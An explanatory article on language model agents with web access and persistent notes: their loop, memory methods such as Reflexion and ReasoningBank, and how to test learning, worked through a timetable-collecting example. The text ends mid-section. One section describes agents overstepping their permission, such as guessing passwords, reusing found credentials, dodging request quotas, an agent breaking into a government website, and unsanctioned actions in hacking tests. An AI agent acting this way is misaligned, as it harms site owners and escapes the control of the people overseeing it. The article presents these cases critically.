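# Language model agents with web access and memory: whether they improve, and how much freedom to give them

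## What the agent consists of and what counts as an obstacle

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model to work towards a goal over many steps. The model on its own only turns text into more text. Software around it carries out the actions specified in that text, such as opening a web page or saving a file, and returns the results to the model, which then selects the next action. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new message after each answer, an agent continues until it ends the task or someone stops it. Many agents can now search the web and keep notes from one task to the next.

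Notes can make an agent better at a recurring job, but a wrong note can mislead the agent every time it reads the file. Web access gives the agent knowledge that the model lacks, but the agent also encounters limits that other people have set on purpose. Anyone who builds or supervises an agent therefore has to judge whether it is improving and decide what it may do when something blocks it.

Suppose a regional travel office asks an agent to collect the current timetables of all local bus operators from their websites, save them in one folder, and keep a notes file on how each site works. The agent repeats the job every month.

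### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness, meaning the software around the model, builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the agent's permissions, and the user's request. If the model responds with a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model instead writes a message to the user, which often reports finished work but can also be a question. By default, the model decides when to stop. The simplest kind of loop in Anthropic's *Loop engineering* ends when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more context.

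For the timetable agent, the goal is the travel office's request. The context is the text the model can read at a given step. At first it holds the request, the tool list and the notes file. The first action is a call to open an operator's timetable page. The result is the text of that page, which is added to the context. The next action is to download the file the page links to.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, put the cycle into symbols. Let o be an observation (a result that the model sees) and a an action. The context at step t is

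cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

and the model selects action aₜ with probability π(aₜ | cₜ). Anything that is missing both from cₜ and from the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training sets, has no influence on the choice. ReAct also widened the set of actions to include thoughts. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it joins the context, where it can break a goal into parts, track progress or adjust a plan.

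Researchers combined the agent's main components between 2022 and 2023. Earlier systems, such as WebGPT (2021), had browsed the web or acted in simulated environments, mostly without free-form reasoning between actions. ReAct combined such reasoning with actions, including Wikipedia searches, using only a few worked examples in the prompt. From 2023, Reflexion and other note-keeping methods also had the model write lessons for its own later attempts. ReAct's influence is clearer than the reason it worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed its performance to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test tasks rather than to the interleaving of reasoning with action.

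### What the harness adds

"Harness" can mean the software that runs a benchmark or the software that runs an agent. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) names four necessary parts of an agent harness and considers what remains when each is missing. Without a loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, the model cannot perceive or change anything beyond its own text. Without context management, history piles up and long tasks suffer. Without control mechanisms (limits, checks, and ordinary code for sensitive steps), nobody can contain the agent or tell whether it did what it reports. Persistent notes are one way of managing context, so de Macedo treats them as optional.

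*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) goes further and treats the whole harness as context management, which should supply everything useful at each step and nothing irrelevant or misleading. Real harnesses only approximate this, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and so reach that limit. Codex then compacts the conversation, replacing the accumulated text with a shorter version. Anthropic's documentation for its programming agent, *How Claude Code works*, warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may get lost in compaction. If the travel office opened with "use only pages that are open to the public", the agent could lose that instruction.

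Web search is another tool in this scheme. Codex lists it alongside the shell, which runs commands. The model issues a query, and the results enter its context like any other tool output.

Persistent notes are text that the agent or its harness stores outside the model and reads back later. Claude Code starts every session with a fresh context, then loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's notes file, whichever limit comes first. A lesson further down has no effect unless the agent opens the rest of the file. People can write standing instructions in a separate file, which also reach the model as text. Anthropic describes both files as context rather than enforced configuration, and tells developers who must block an action to use a hook, which is code that runs whatever the model decides. An instruction such as "never log in to operators' sites" makes a login less likely,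 while a hook can prevent it. Even enforced limits may not cover every tool. The Codex sandbox, which restricts file and network access, covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

### Where an improvement can sit

Suppose that the timetable agent does better in June than it did in May. To say what has improved, it helps to write the agent's lasting make-up as a pair and an update as a change in that pair:

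(θ, s) → (θ′, s′)

Here θ is the model's weights and s is the state that the harness stores outside them, such as notes and saved procedures. *Continual Learning Exam* (CLE Team, 2026) gives a fuller version, (θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ), where e is the experience available for learning (records of actions and results, and any feedback) and U is whatever procedure turns that experience into an update.

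An agent can improve within one attempt without a change in either term. It tries a link, sees an error and tries another because the error is now in its context. That benefit is lost when the attempt ends unless something records the error.

If the weights are fixed, the agent can improve across attempts only through a change in s, so the rule becomes (θ, s) → (θ, s′). For example, in May the agent notes that one operator publishes its summer timetable in a separate file, and in June it reads the note and goes straight to that file. Everything it learns has to be stored as text or other material, and the harness has to retrieve that material at the right moment. If someone deletes the notes file, the agent loses what it learned. A person can also read the file and delete individual entries.

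In retraining, developers use records of past attempts to adjust the weights, θ. The change persists without any note in the context, but it is harder to inspect or undo than a note. Retraining also risks overwriting what the model has already learned, a problem that research on neural networks demonstrated in 1989.

In its step-by-step model of an agent, the CLE Team counts the current context as part of the state, so even adaptation within an attempt changes s. Limiting s to what survives the end of an attempt separates that adaptation from lasting change, which suits the question of whether an agent gets better from month to month. The team also separates the agent's state from the state of the world it works in. An application record belongs to the world, while a summary that the harness loads into the context belongs to the agent. This distinction matters because if half of the May files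 in the timetable folder are still valid, the June run will finish sooner even if the agent has learned nothing.

### Pursuing a goal, judged by behaviour

For most practical purposes, what an agent "wants" can be defined by its behaviour. An agent pursues a goal if, when it meets an obstacle, it tries another way to reach the same goal. The timetable agent does this when it finds a dead link, searches for the new page and fetches the timetable from there. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) uses nearly the same test and calls it goal persistence. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, describes an AI as wanting "in the behaviorist sense" when it keeps reorienting towards a target whatever gets in the way.

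An agent can fall short of this by keeping its goal but failing to change its methods. Yao and colleagues saw ReAct get stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions. They labelled by hand a sample of its failures on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages, and 47% were reasoning errors, a category that included these loops. An agent can also fall short by abandoning its goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports a test, adapted from psychology, of how firmly a participant sticks to a chosen goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its first goal in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those, almost regardless of external conditions. Centaur, a model trained on data from human psychology experiments, switched more often than the task required. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the human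 participants. Persistence seems to vary a good deal between models, and too much of it is also a fault.

The definition does not cover inner motives, and behaviour alone is a poor guide to them. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an agent that fails may lack the ability, and an agent that behaves well may have some other goal that good behaviour happens to serve. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, find its way to a goal square on a grid. Where a locked door blocked the path, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Someone who had watched only the runs with the door would have concluded that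 the agent fetched the key just to open the door. The other runs suggest that it is somewhat drawn to keys even when they are useless.

Researchers also disagree about how much follows from the behavioural sense of "wanting". Soares holds that being good at long tasks and wanting in this sense are more or less the same thing. Paul Christiano replied that the word can be defined that way but that this does not support the usual worries about AI. Those worries concern goals that people can neither control nor test, whereas a system that adapts to obstacles in getting X because its prompt asks for X would have a different goal if given a different prompt.

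Some evidence from inside a model fits Christiano's picture, though the setting is narrow. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, an open programming model, lists of two to four small coding tasks. They found 122 attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, whose output encodes the next sub-task before the model writes any of it. When they copied that output into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same operation in the new syntax. In their account, the model frequently re-reads the goal from the task text, compares it with the progress so far and does what remains, without appearing to carry the goal along from word to word. By changing what the heads read midway, they could redirect the model to another sub-task. They add that models of this size do not robustly persist past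 planted obstacles, so the finding concerns how a model holds a goal, not how persistently it pursues one. If large agents work in a similar way, which this experiment cannot settle, an instruction that compaction removes from the context may also disappear from the agent's goal.

A supervisor can ask how an agent behaves when it meets an obstacle without first settling the dispute over what real incidents show about agents' motives.

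### Knowledge, resources, permission

An obstacle is anything that stops the agent's current plan. The right response depends on what the agent lacks.

In June, the page where one operator kept its timetables no longer exists. The agent doesn't know the new address, and the travel office would welcome nearly anything it does to find it, for example following the site's menu, running a web search, or looking for a newer link on the city's transport page. Ordinary faults, such as a script that cannot read a file format, belong in the same category. The office most wants the agent to persist when it meets obstacles of this kind.

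Another operator allows each visitor a fixed number of requests a day, and the agent has used them up by noon. This obstacle is a shortage of resources, which more searching won't fix. The agent can wait until tomorrow, work on other operators in the meantime, or ask for a larger allowance. It may not pose as a second visitor to get another quota, because the quota is also the operator's decision about how much traffic one visitor may cause. A cap on the agent's own running time or budget is simpler, because the travel office can raise it.

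The third site asks for a login, and nobody gave the agent an account. The agent knows where the timetables are and has time to fetch them, but it lacks permission, which only someone with the authority can grant. It may ask the travel office to obtain an account, look for a copy that the operator publishes openly, or report the gap and go on with the rest. If it guessed a password, or used credentials it found in another file, it would go outside its scope, which is the actions and systems that the person in charge has authorised for the task.

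The loop does not distinguish between these cases. The harness appends each result to the context in the same way, and an agent that is good at finding another way to a moved page will also have other ways to try getting past a login page. Web servers do send different codes: 404 for a page not found, 429 for too many requests, and 401 or 403 for a visitor without access. But some sites return 404 for pages that exist but that the visitor isn't allowed to see, so an apparent gap in knowledge can be a refusal.

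Persistence at the wrong kind of obstacle has already had consequences outside the laboratory. Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website after meeting blocks while researching public healthcare spending. The government later criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to notify it. In tests of hacking ability by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. The institute said that set-up errors had made some tasks difficult or impossible to complete as intended, and that some agents then looked for other approaches, including some outside the scope. The rate in these tests is weak evidence of how often a timetable agent would overstep, but the tests do show that a badly specified task can push an agent towards the edge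 of its scope.

The distinction matters more because the agent keeps a notes file. If the agent once gets past a login it had no permission to use and records how, later runs may begin with that record in their context. An entry such as "timetables need an account, ask the office" would save just as much time next month and leave the decision to the people authorized to make it.

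## Choosing what the agent records from past attempts

Anyone who builds an agent that keeps notes has to decide what to store, when to store it, how to retrieve it and when to delete it.

Suppose that in July the timetable agent opens the timetable page of one operator, Hillside Buses, downloads the PDF linked at the top, saves it and reports that it has finished. Two days later a clerk opens the file and finds that the timetable expired on 31 May. The current one was in a table further down the same page. The full record of this attempt, with the agent's actions, the results it saw and the outcome, is called a trajectory. The agent could keep the trajectory as it is or draw a lesson from it, meaning a rule, summary or procedure for later use.

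### What to store

The simplest choice is to keep everything that fits in the context and let the model pick out the useful parts at every step. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, tested something close to this on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email. They gave DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, as many worked examples from the training tasks as would fit, and its average score rose from 42.4% to 46.0%. With written lessons instead of examples, it reached 59.4%.

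A harness can also store trajectories outside the model and load only those from similar tasks. It finds them with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A raw trajectory preserves the exact actions, which helps when the next task needs nearly the same ones. But it is long, and the model has to work out which steps mattered. The Hillside trajectory would even look like an example to follow if the harness had saved it before the clerk complained.

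Another option is to have the model explain its failure before it tries again. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built a loop around this idea:

1. An actor, for example a ReAct agent, attempts the task and produces a trajectory τₜ.
2. An evaluator scores the trajectory, rₜ = Mₑ(τₜ). The score can be as crude as pass or fail.
3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections. It then writes a short text about which action led the attempt astray and what to do instead.
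4. The harness adds this reflection to the memory, which holds only the last few, usually one to three.
5. The actor starts the same task afresh with the reflections in its context. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts a result or the attempts run out.

One test used 134 household tasks, such as finding a mug and examining it under a lamp, in a text simulation called ALFWorld. The baseline was a ReAct agent that could also start over after a failure but wrote no reflections. After 12 rounds, the Reflexion agent had solved 130 tasks, a success rate 22 percentage points higher than that of the baseline, which had stopped improving after about six rounds. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, Reflexion raised GPT-4's accuracy from 39% to 51%. When the agent was given the relevant Wikipedia text in a variant of this test, reflections added 8 percentage points beyond what it gained from rereading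 the record of its latest attempt. The method failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections were unhelpful. All these scores come from 2023 models. They also measure repeated attempts at the same task, so they don't show that a reflection helps with a new one.

In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) looked for lessons that carry over to new tasks. Their agent works through a set of training tasks, retrying failures with Reflexion. GPT-4 then compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, identifies patterns shared by successes at different tasks, and uses what it finds to edit a list of rules. In the test, a GPT-3.5 agent received the whole list plus the most similar successful trajectories and had one try at each new task. It solved 59% of ALFWorld tasks, against 40%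 for ReAct, and 39% of HotpotQA questions, against 28%.

Rules alone scored higher than trajectories alone on HotpotQA (36% against 31%) but lower on ALFWorld (50% against 55%), where success depends on exact actions. When Zhao and colleagues also fed Reflexion's reflections into the rule-writing step, the HotpotQA score dropped from 39% to 29%. They suspect that invented explanations in some reflections misled the model that wrote the rules.

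An agent can also record lessons as routines, which Wang, Mao and colleagues call workflows in *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024). Each workflow has a description of its purpose and a series of steps, and each step includes the state of the page, the reasoning and the action. The model replaces specific details with placeholders, so that a search for dry cat food becomes a search for any product. It can also build on older workflows, for example by extending "find a place by its name" to "get the zip code of a place". Wang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of shops, forums and similar sites. Their agent completed 35.5% of the tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier autonomous agent and 15.0% for a version of that earlier agent that saw pages in the same format as theirs.

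Stored routines can also be programs. *Voyager* (2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft and builds a library of skills written as code. One component proposes the next task, another writes a program for it, and the agent adds the program to the library once it works. Later programs can call earlier ones, and the agent could use its library to solve new tasks in a new Minecraft world. For the travel office, a skill might be a script that reads the table on Hillside's page. The script would repeat exactly the same steps every month, but a redesign of the page could break it.

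Zhang and colleagues' method, ACE, maintains a playbook, a long list of separate entries. Each entry has an identifier, a short piece of advice, and counts of how often it helped or harmed. After each attempt, one model draws lessons from the trajectory, another turns them into proposed entries, and ordinary code merges these into the list. ACE makes small edits because rewriting all the notes at once can erase most of them. In one run of an older method, a model that rewrote all its notes at every step cut them from 18,282 tokens (word pieces) to 122, and accuracy fell below that of an agent without notes.

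The 59.4% on AppWorld came from a playbook that the system wrote beforehand, with access to correct answers for the training tasks. Without those answers it scored 57.2%, and an agent that built its playbook during the test scored 56.1%. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) presents a rival method that also lets the procedure for writing the notes evolve, and reports higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer trial runs.

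Some useful notes are plain facts. *Mem0* (2025) presents a general memory system for agents. According to *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), the system automatically extracts single facts and preferences from interactions and stores them in a graph that the agent can query. From a fact such as "The office wants one file per operator," the agent can learn what people want, but not how to recover from a failed download.

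ReasoningBank, a method from Google and several universities, stores short pieces of strategy and draws them from failures as well as successes. Each item has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, set out the following procedure for each new task:

1. The harness embeds the task description as a vector u and compares it with the vector v of every earlier task, using the cosine similarity u·v / (|u||v|). By default it picks the single most similar task.
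2. It loads the items from that task into the agent's instructions. The agent has to state at each step whether it will use them.
3. The agent carries out the task.
4. The same language model, in a separate call, reads the request and the trajectory and labels the attempt a success or a failure.
5. The model then writes up to three new items. After a success, the prompt asks why the attempt worked. After a failure, it asks what went wrong and how to prevent it.
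6. The harness appends the items to the store and deletes nothing.

*ReasoningBank*, Google's short account of the method (Yan and Lee, 2026), gives an example of what recording failures can add. An agent that records only its successes might learn just the rule to click "Load More". If it also records a failure, it might learn to check first which page it is on, so that it doesn't get caught in endless scrolling.

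For the main test, Ouyang and colleagues ran 684 WebArena tasks one after another, starting with an empty memory store and without giving the agent any correct answers. They tested the same agent with ReasoningBank, without memory, and with two older methods, Synapse (which retrieves raw trajectories) and Agent Workflow Memory. All three memory methods used the same retrieval and storage, so only the content of the notes differed. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

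| Notes | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Raw trajectories (Synapse) | 42.1% | 47.7% | 42.6% |
| Workflows (Agent Workflow Memory) | 44.1% | 47.6% | 40.8% |
| ReasoningBank | 48.8% | 53.9% | 46.3% |

Agents using ReasoningBank scored 4.6 to 8.3 points higher than agents without memory. They also gained 4.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs. ReasoningBank used only about 4% more tokens per task, including those spent judging attempts and writing memories.

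The older methods did much worse than their first results suggested. Workflows had added at least 12 points with GPT-4 in 2024, but with these newer models they added at most 3.6 points and lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by about one. Part of the difference may come from the new set-up, and the inventors of a competing method ran the comparison, so independent tests matter. Even so, a builder shouldn't expect a gain reported for an old model to carry over to a new one.

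There is less evidence that learning from failures helps. On WebArena's 187 shopping tasks, ReasoningBank completed 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well, a difference of about six tasks. Agent Workflow Memory fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when it also received failures, plausibly because it turns each attempt into a routine to follow, so a failed attempt becomes a bad routine.

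### When to write, and who says that the attempt failed

Most of these methods write a record at the end of an attempt, because the attempt cannot be judged before then. Depending on that judgement, the agent uses the record as an example to follow or a mistake to avoid.

| Method | When it writes | Where the verdict comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | after each failed attempt | a fixed rule, a model, a known answer or the agent's own tests |
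| ExpeL | after a training phase, before use | success signals from the training tasks |
| Agent Workflow Memory | before use, or after each apparent success | worked examples, or a model as judge |
| Voyager | after a task passes its check | a critic model, with errors and feedback from the game |
| ACE | after each attempt | results of running code, or correct answers |
| ReasoningBank | after each attempt | the agent's own model as judge |

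The table omits Mem0 because extracting a fact doesn't require judging the whole attempt. Somebody still has to correct the fact if it is wrong. *VoyagerVision* (2025) explains that in Voyager, the critic's feedback also guides a new attempt when a task fails.

Agents often have to judge their own work because they can't get outside feedback, and Reflexion's programming experiments show how mistakes in that judgment can lower accuracy. The agent wrote up to six tests for its own program and submitted the program if it passed. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, only 1.4% of the programs that passed were wrong, and accuracy rose from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, a similar set, 16.3% were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. A false pass does more damage than a false failure because the agent submits a faulty program, whereas after a false failure it can look again and may notice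 that the test was wrong.

Having no tests at all was worse. On 50 hard Rust programming exercises, GPT-4 alone solved 60%. It solved 68% with both tests and reflections, but only 52% with reflections and no tests, because it kept revising programs that may already have been correct.

ACE shows the same dependence on feedback. In AppWorld, the agent writes code that either runs or produces an error, so it learns something from each attempt even without the correct answer. FiNER, a benchmark in which a model labels terms in financial documents, provides no such signal. When an agent updated its playbook as it worked through FiNER, its score rose from 70.7% to 76.7% if it saw the correct answers and fell to 67.3% if it didn't.

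ReasoningBank seems to tolerate more judging errors than Reflexion. Its judge agreed with the true outcome in only 72.7% of the shopping tasks. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of varying accuracy by randomly flipping a share of the true labels. Success rates were similar for judges between 70% and 90% accurate and highest with perfect labels. One likely reason is that a wrong verdict in ReasoningBank affects only the notes, which the agent may ignore, whereas in Reflexion it can end the task. Random errors are also milder than repeated ones, and a judge built on the same model as the agent may misread the same situation in the same way every time.

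The Hillside run is such a case. The agent had downloaded a file with the right title from the right page, so it would probably have graded itself a success. If the model had then been asked why the attempt worked, it might have written "download the PDF at the top of the page", and the mistake would have been recorded as advice for later attempts. The clerk's complaint prevents this only if the harness waits for it or can revise the verdict later. A simple automatic check, such as comparing the expiry date in the file with today's date, would have caught the error in July.

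Such a check needn't be perfect. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, state when it pays to accept new lessons. Let p be the share of proposed lessons that help, G their average gain and L the average loss from the others. Let α and β be the shares of helpful and harmful lessons that pass the check. New lessons improve the agent on average exactly when

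pαG > (1 − p)βL

Suppose 60% of the timetable agent's lessons save two minutes a month each, and the rest waste five minutes each. If the agent accepts every lesson, it loses time overall, because it saves an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 minutes per lesson and wastes 0.4 × 5 = 2. If a check passes 90% of the helpful lessons and half of the harmful ones, the savings fall to 1.08 minutes and the waste to 1.0, so the notes save slightly more time than they waste. A second check multiplies the benefit if its errors are independent of the first's, but adds nothing if it lets through exactly the same bad lessons. This is a reason not to have one model grade its own work twice.

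An agent can also wait to record lessons until it has tried the same task several times. When Ouyang and colleagues let ReasoningBank compare five attempts at each task before drawing lessons, the success rate on WebArena with Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 48.8% to 51.8%. The extra attempts cost money, and on a live website they may have side effects, such as using up the operator's daily quota of requests.

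### How to retrieve

A harness can load all its lessons every time, as Reflexion does with its short memory, ExpeL with its list of rules, and ACE with its long playbook. This costs less than the amount of text suggests, because providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed. In a test with GPT-5.1, Zhang and colleagues found that such caching cut the bill for input by 82.6%. However, some of the loaded lessons can still be irrelevant or wrong for the task at hand.

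What the agent loads from memory makes a large difference. In ExpeL's ALFWorld test, the agent solved 59% of tasks when it received trajectories from the most similar tasks, but only 42.5% when it received randomly chosen successful ones, barely more than ReAct's 40%. Loading more can also lower the success rate. With ReasoningBank, the agent completed 49.7% of the WebArena shopping tasks when it had lessons from one past task in context, 46.0% with two and 44.4% with four, compared with 39.0% without memory. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that extra experiences introduce conflicts and noise.

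Two tasks can have similar descriptions even though a lesson from one does not apply to the other. Cheng and colleagues isolated this problem using a code-repair benchmark whose tasks fall into families, such as range-boundary errors or sorting errors. They held the lessons and the finished programs fixed and changed only which tasks received a lesson. Without lessons, the agent scored 0.775 on average. A lesson that had passed its tests on one family lowered the score to 0.713 when every task received it, but raised it to 0.816 when only tasks from that family did. However, the benchmark labels each task with its family, and real tasks rarely come with such labels.

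The timetable agent has a natural label in the operator's name. Consider two lessons that a model might draw from the July trajectory once the clerk has reported the failure:

- **Too broad:** "PDF timetables are out of date. Copy the table from the web page instead."
- **With its conditions:** "Hillside Buses: the PDF at the top of the timetable page may have expired. Check the end date on its first page. If it has passed, use the table further down. Noted in July 2026 after the office rejected the file."

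In August, the broad lesson happens to work at Hillside because the table on the page is current. It causes an error at the next operator, whose web page lists only the main stops while its PDF lists them all. The agent skips the PDF, saves an incomplete timetable and may grade the attempt as a success.

The harness loads the second lesson only when the agent gets to Hillside. Hillside has since replaced its PDF, so when the agent checks the date, it finds that the file is valid and downloads it. The harness doesn't load the lesson for the other operator, so the agent downloads the complete PDF as before.

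A general lesson can still be sound. "Check the end date before saving any timetable" applies to every operator and takes a few seconds. The broad lesson above fails because it rules out a whole type of source after one bad file.

The prompts in published methods are written to produce general lessons. ExpeL prompts the model for rules that apply everywhere and don't mention particular trials, and ReasoningBank prompts it for strategies that aren't tied to specific websites. General lessons suit an agent that keeps encountering unfamiliar sites. If an agent visits the same sites every month, the builder should change the prompt so that each lesson names the site and states when it applies. Agent Workflow Memory is closer to this, since Wang and colleagues ran it separately for each website.

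### When to delete

Even notes that were right when written go out of date. Reflexion keeps only the last few reflections. This works for repeated attempts at one task, but an agent whose work follows a yearly cycle would lose what it learned about the December timetable change long before the next December.

ExpeL has the model vote on which rules to keep. Each new rule starts with a count of two, which rises when the model endorses or edits the rule and falls when the model finds that it contradicts or duplicates another. The harness deletes a rule when its count reaches zero. Because the same kind of model writes the rules and votes on them, a plausible mistake may survive. ACE removes entries that nearly repeat each other and counts helpful and harmful uses, which a person can use to decide which remaining entries to inspect first.

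Ouyang and colleagues designed ReasoningBank to delete nothing so that they could test the content of the notes on its own. The store therefore grows with every task. *Auto-Dreamer* describes the result as a substantial token overhead, which is hard to reconcile with the 4% overhead that Ouyang and colleagues measured. Loading lessons from only one past task keeps the context small however large the store becomes, but the harness can still choose an outdated lesson.

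The Hillside note includes the conditions under which it applies, so if the operator redesigns its page and the table disappears, the agent can see that the note no longer fits and mark it for deletion. The note's date and reason also let a clerk judge whether to keep it. The broad lesson has neither, so someone reading it a year later can't tell that it is based on a single expired file.

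## Testing whether the agent improves with experience

Suppose the travel office checks after each run how many of its 20 bus operators have a complete and current timetable in the folder. In July the agent gets 8 right, and in September it gets 11. The agent might have got 11 in September even without the notes file, so the increase alone doesn't show that the notes helped.

### Other reasons for a rising score

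September may have been an easier month, with fewer operators changing their timetables. The model's supplier may have released a better version in August. The three extra timetables could also be files from an earlier run that were still valid.

Benchmarks can mislead in similar ways. *Continual Learning Exam* consists of chains of five work assignments, called levels, and an agent has to pass each level to reach the next. The CLE Team tested 17 combinations of model and harness. Among tasks in which the agent had passed the previous level, the median pass rate rose from 55% at the second level to 80% at the fifth, even though the average checklist for a level grew from 19 items to 37. The rate rose partly because each agent had already dropped out of the tasks that suited it least. For seven of the 17 combinations, fewer than ten tasks remained at the last step. Experience may have helped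 too, but these figures cannot separate its effect from that of selection.

A second attempt raises the score even if the agent remembers nothing of the first. If an agent succeeds 40% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) of succeeding at least once in two tries. Testing whether notes help therefore requires comparing an agent that retries with them to one that retries without them, as Shinn and colleagues did for Reflexion.

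Finally, a strong model can score well without learning anything. In *CONTINUAL LEARNING BENCH*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) had agents play 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed habits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 340 big blinds (the larger compulsory bet, used here as a unit) when it could see all its earlier hands and 317 when it could see none, so memory added only 23. GPT-5.4 did worse with memory, winning 96 compared with 134 without it. Comparing only the totals with memory would therefore exaggerate Sonnet's advantage as a learner.

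### A control without memory

The poker comparison works because the researchers ran each system in two ways. In a stateful run the system has its past experience available, and in a stateless run it starts afresh on every task. The gain on task t is the difference between the two rewards:

gₜ = rₜ(stateful) − rₜ(stateless)

A task that is hard for the system is hard in both runs, so its difficulty largely cancels out. To compare tasks with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room for improvement that the stateless run left:

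normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

Suppose the timetable agent gets 8 of 20 operators right without its notes and 11 with them, which is 0.40 and 0.55 on a scale with maximum 1. Another agent gets 16 right without notes and 17 with them, or 0.80 and 0.85. The calculation is:

- (0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%
- (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%

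Each agent closed a quarter of its gap to a perfect score, although with notes the first got three more timetables right and the second only one more. Normalised gain can also change sharply when the score without notes is already high. An agent that gets 19 of 20 right without notes has a normalised gain of 100% if it gets one more right with them, and −100% if it gets one fewer. It therefore makes sense to report the plain scores alongside the normalised gain.

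The control can reveal learning only if the tasks give the agent something to learn. Asawa and colleagues require that a system start well below the maximum score, that the tasks share some hidden structure the model cannot know from its training, and that early tasks give the agent information it can use later. Bus operators' websites meet these conditions fairly well, since each has quirks that stay the same from month to month and that an agent discovers only by using the site.

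The order of the tasks also matters. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on the same household and science tasks in two orders, easy to hard and hard to easy. ExpRAG, a simple agent that retrieves its most similar past tasks, solved 57% in the first order and 69% in the second. The baseline solved 41%, so ExpRAG's advantage was 16 or 28 percentage points, depending on the order. A single run in one order is therefore not enough for a firm conclusion.

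A test should also include a change midway that makes some of the agent's old notes wrong. Without this change, an agent that never checks its notes gets the same score as one that does.

The travel office could build such a test from saved copies of the operators' websites, because the live sites might change between runs. The agent would process all the copies twice, once with its notes and once starting each operator with an empty notes file, using the same model, tools and time limit. Someone would restore the folder to the same state before each run, so that any benefit from leftover files isn't mistaken for learning. The office would repeat the test with the operators in several orders and replace a few copies with redesigned ones halfway through.

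### When the agent has to discover what to remember

Continual Learning Bench applies this design to six kinds of work. Two or three specialists reviewed whether each task was realistic and whether experience should help.

| Task | Length | What the agent can learn | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring radio spectrum | 90 scans | which transmitters exist, including silent ones | more channels become active |
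| Fixing software bugs | 19 bugs | where the relevant code and tests are | a second project replaces the first |
| Predicting patient survival | 20 rounds | which traits matter in an invented disease | each of five studies records different variables |
| Querying a database | 40 questions | the layout of the tables and the units they use | a migration after question 20 |
| Playing poker | 120 hands | the opponent's habits | the opponent changes four times |
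| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 yearly rounds | growth rates and the effect of prices | the agent sees a different store's data |

In the database task, an agent can earn more reward by using what it learned from earlier questions. It answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon products and reviews, and may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. A correct answer after q queries earns 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The researchers abbreviated the column names, stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products, and added columns that look useful but aren't. For one question, the agent must count the verified purchases of electronics. An agent that already knows the right table and column needs one query and earns 0.93. An agent that has to find them again needs two or three and earns 0.87 or 0.80.

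After question 20, the database changes. For example, a new column holds the current electronics prices, while the old column still holds outdated ones. A query the agent learned earlier still runs without an error, so the agent gets no direct sign that its knowledge is out of date.

Asawa and colleagues compared several ways of keeping experience. The simplest, full context, keeps the whole history in the model's context as long as it fits. With the notepad, the model updates a page of notes at every turn. They also tested Mem0, which extracts and retrieves individual memories, and ACE, which maintains a playbook of advice. Claude Code and Codex ran each task as one long conversation with automatic compaction. The researchers ran every system except Codex through each task five times with memory, usually with the instances in a different order.

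The table gives the averages over the six tasks, sorted by gain. Normalised reward uses the same kind of formula as normalised gain but always subtracts GPT-5.4's stateless score. It measures how good a system is overall, and a negative value means the system did worse than GPT-5.4 without memory.

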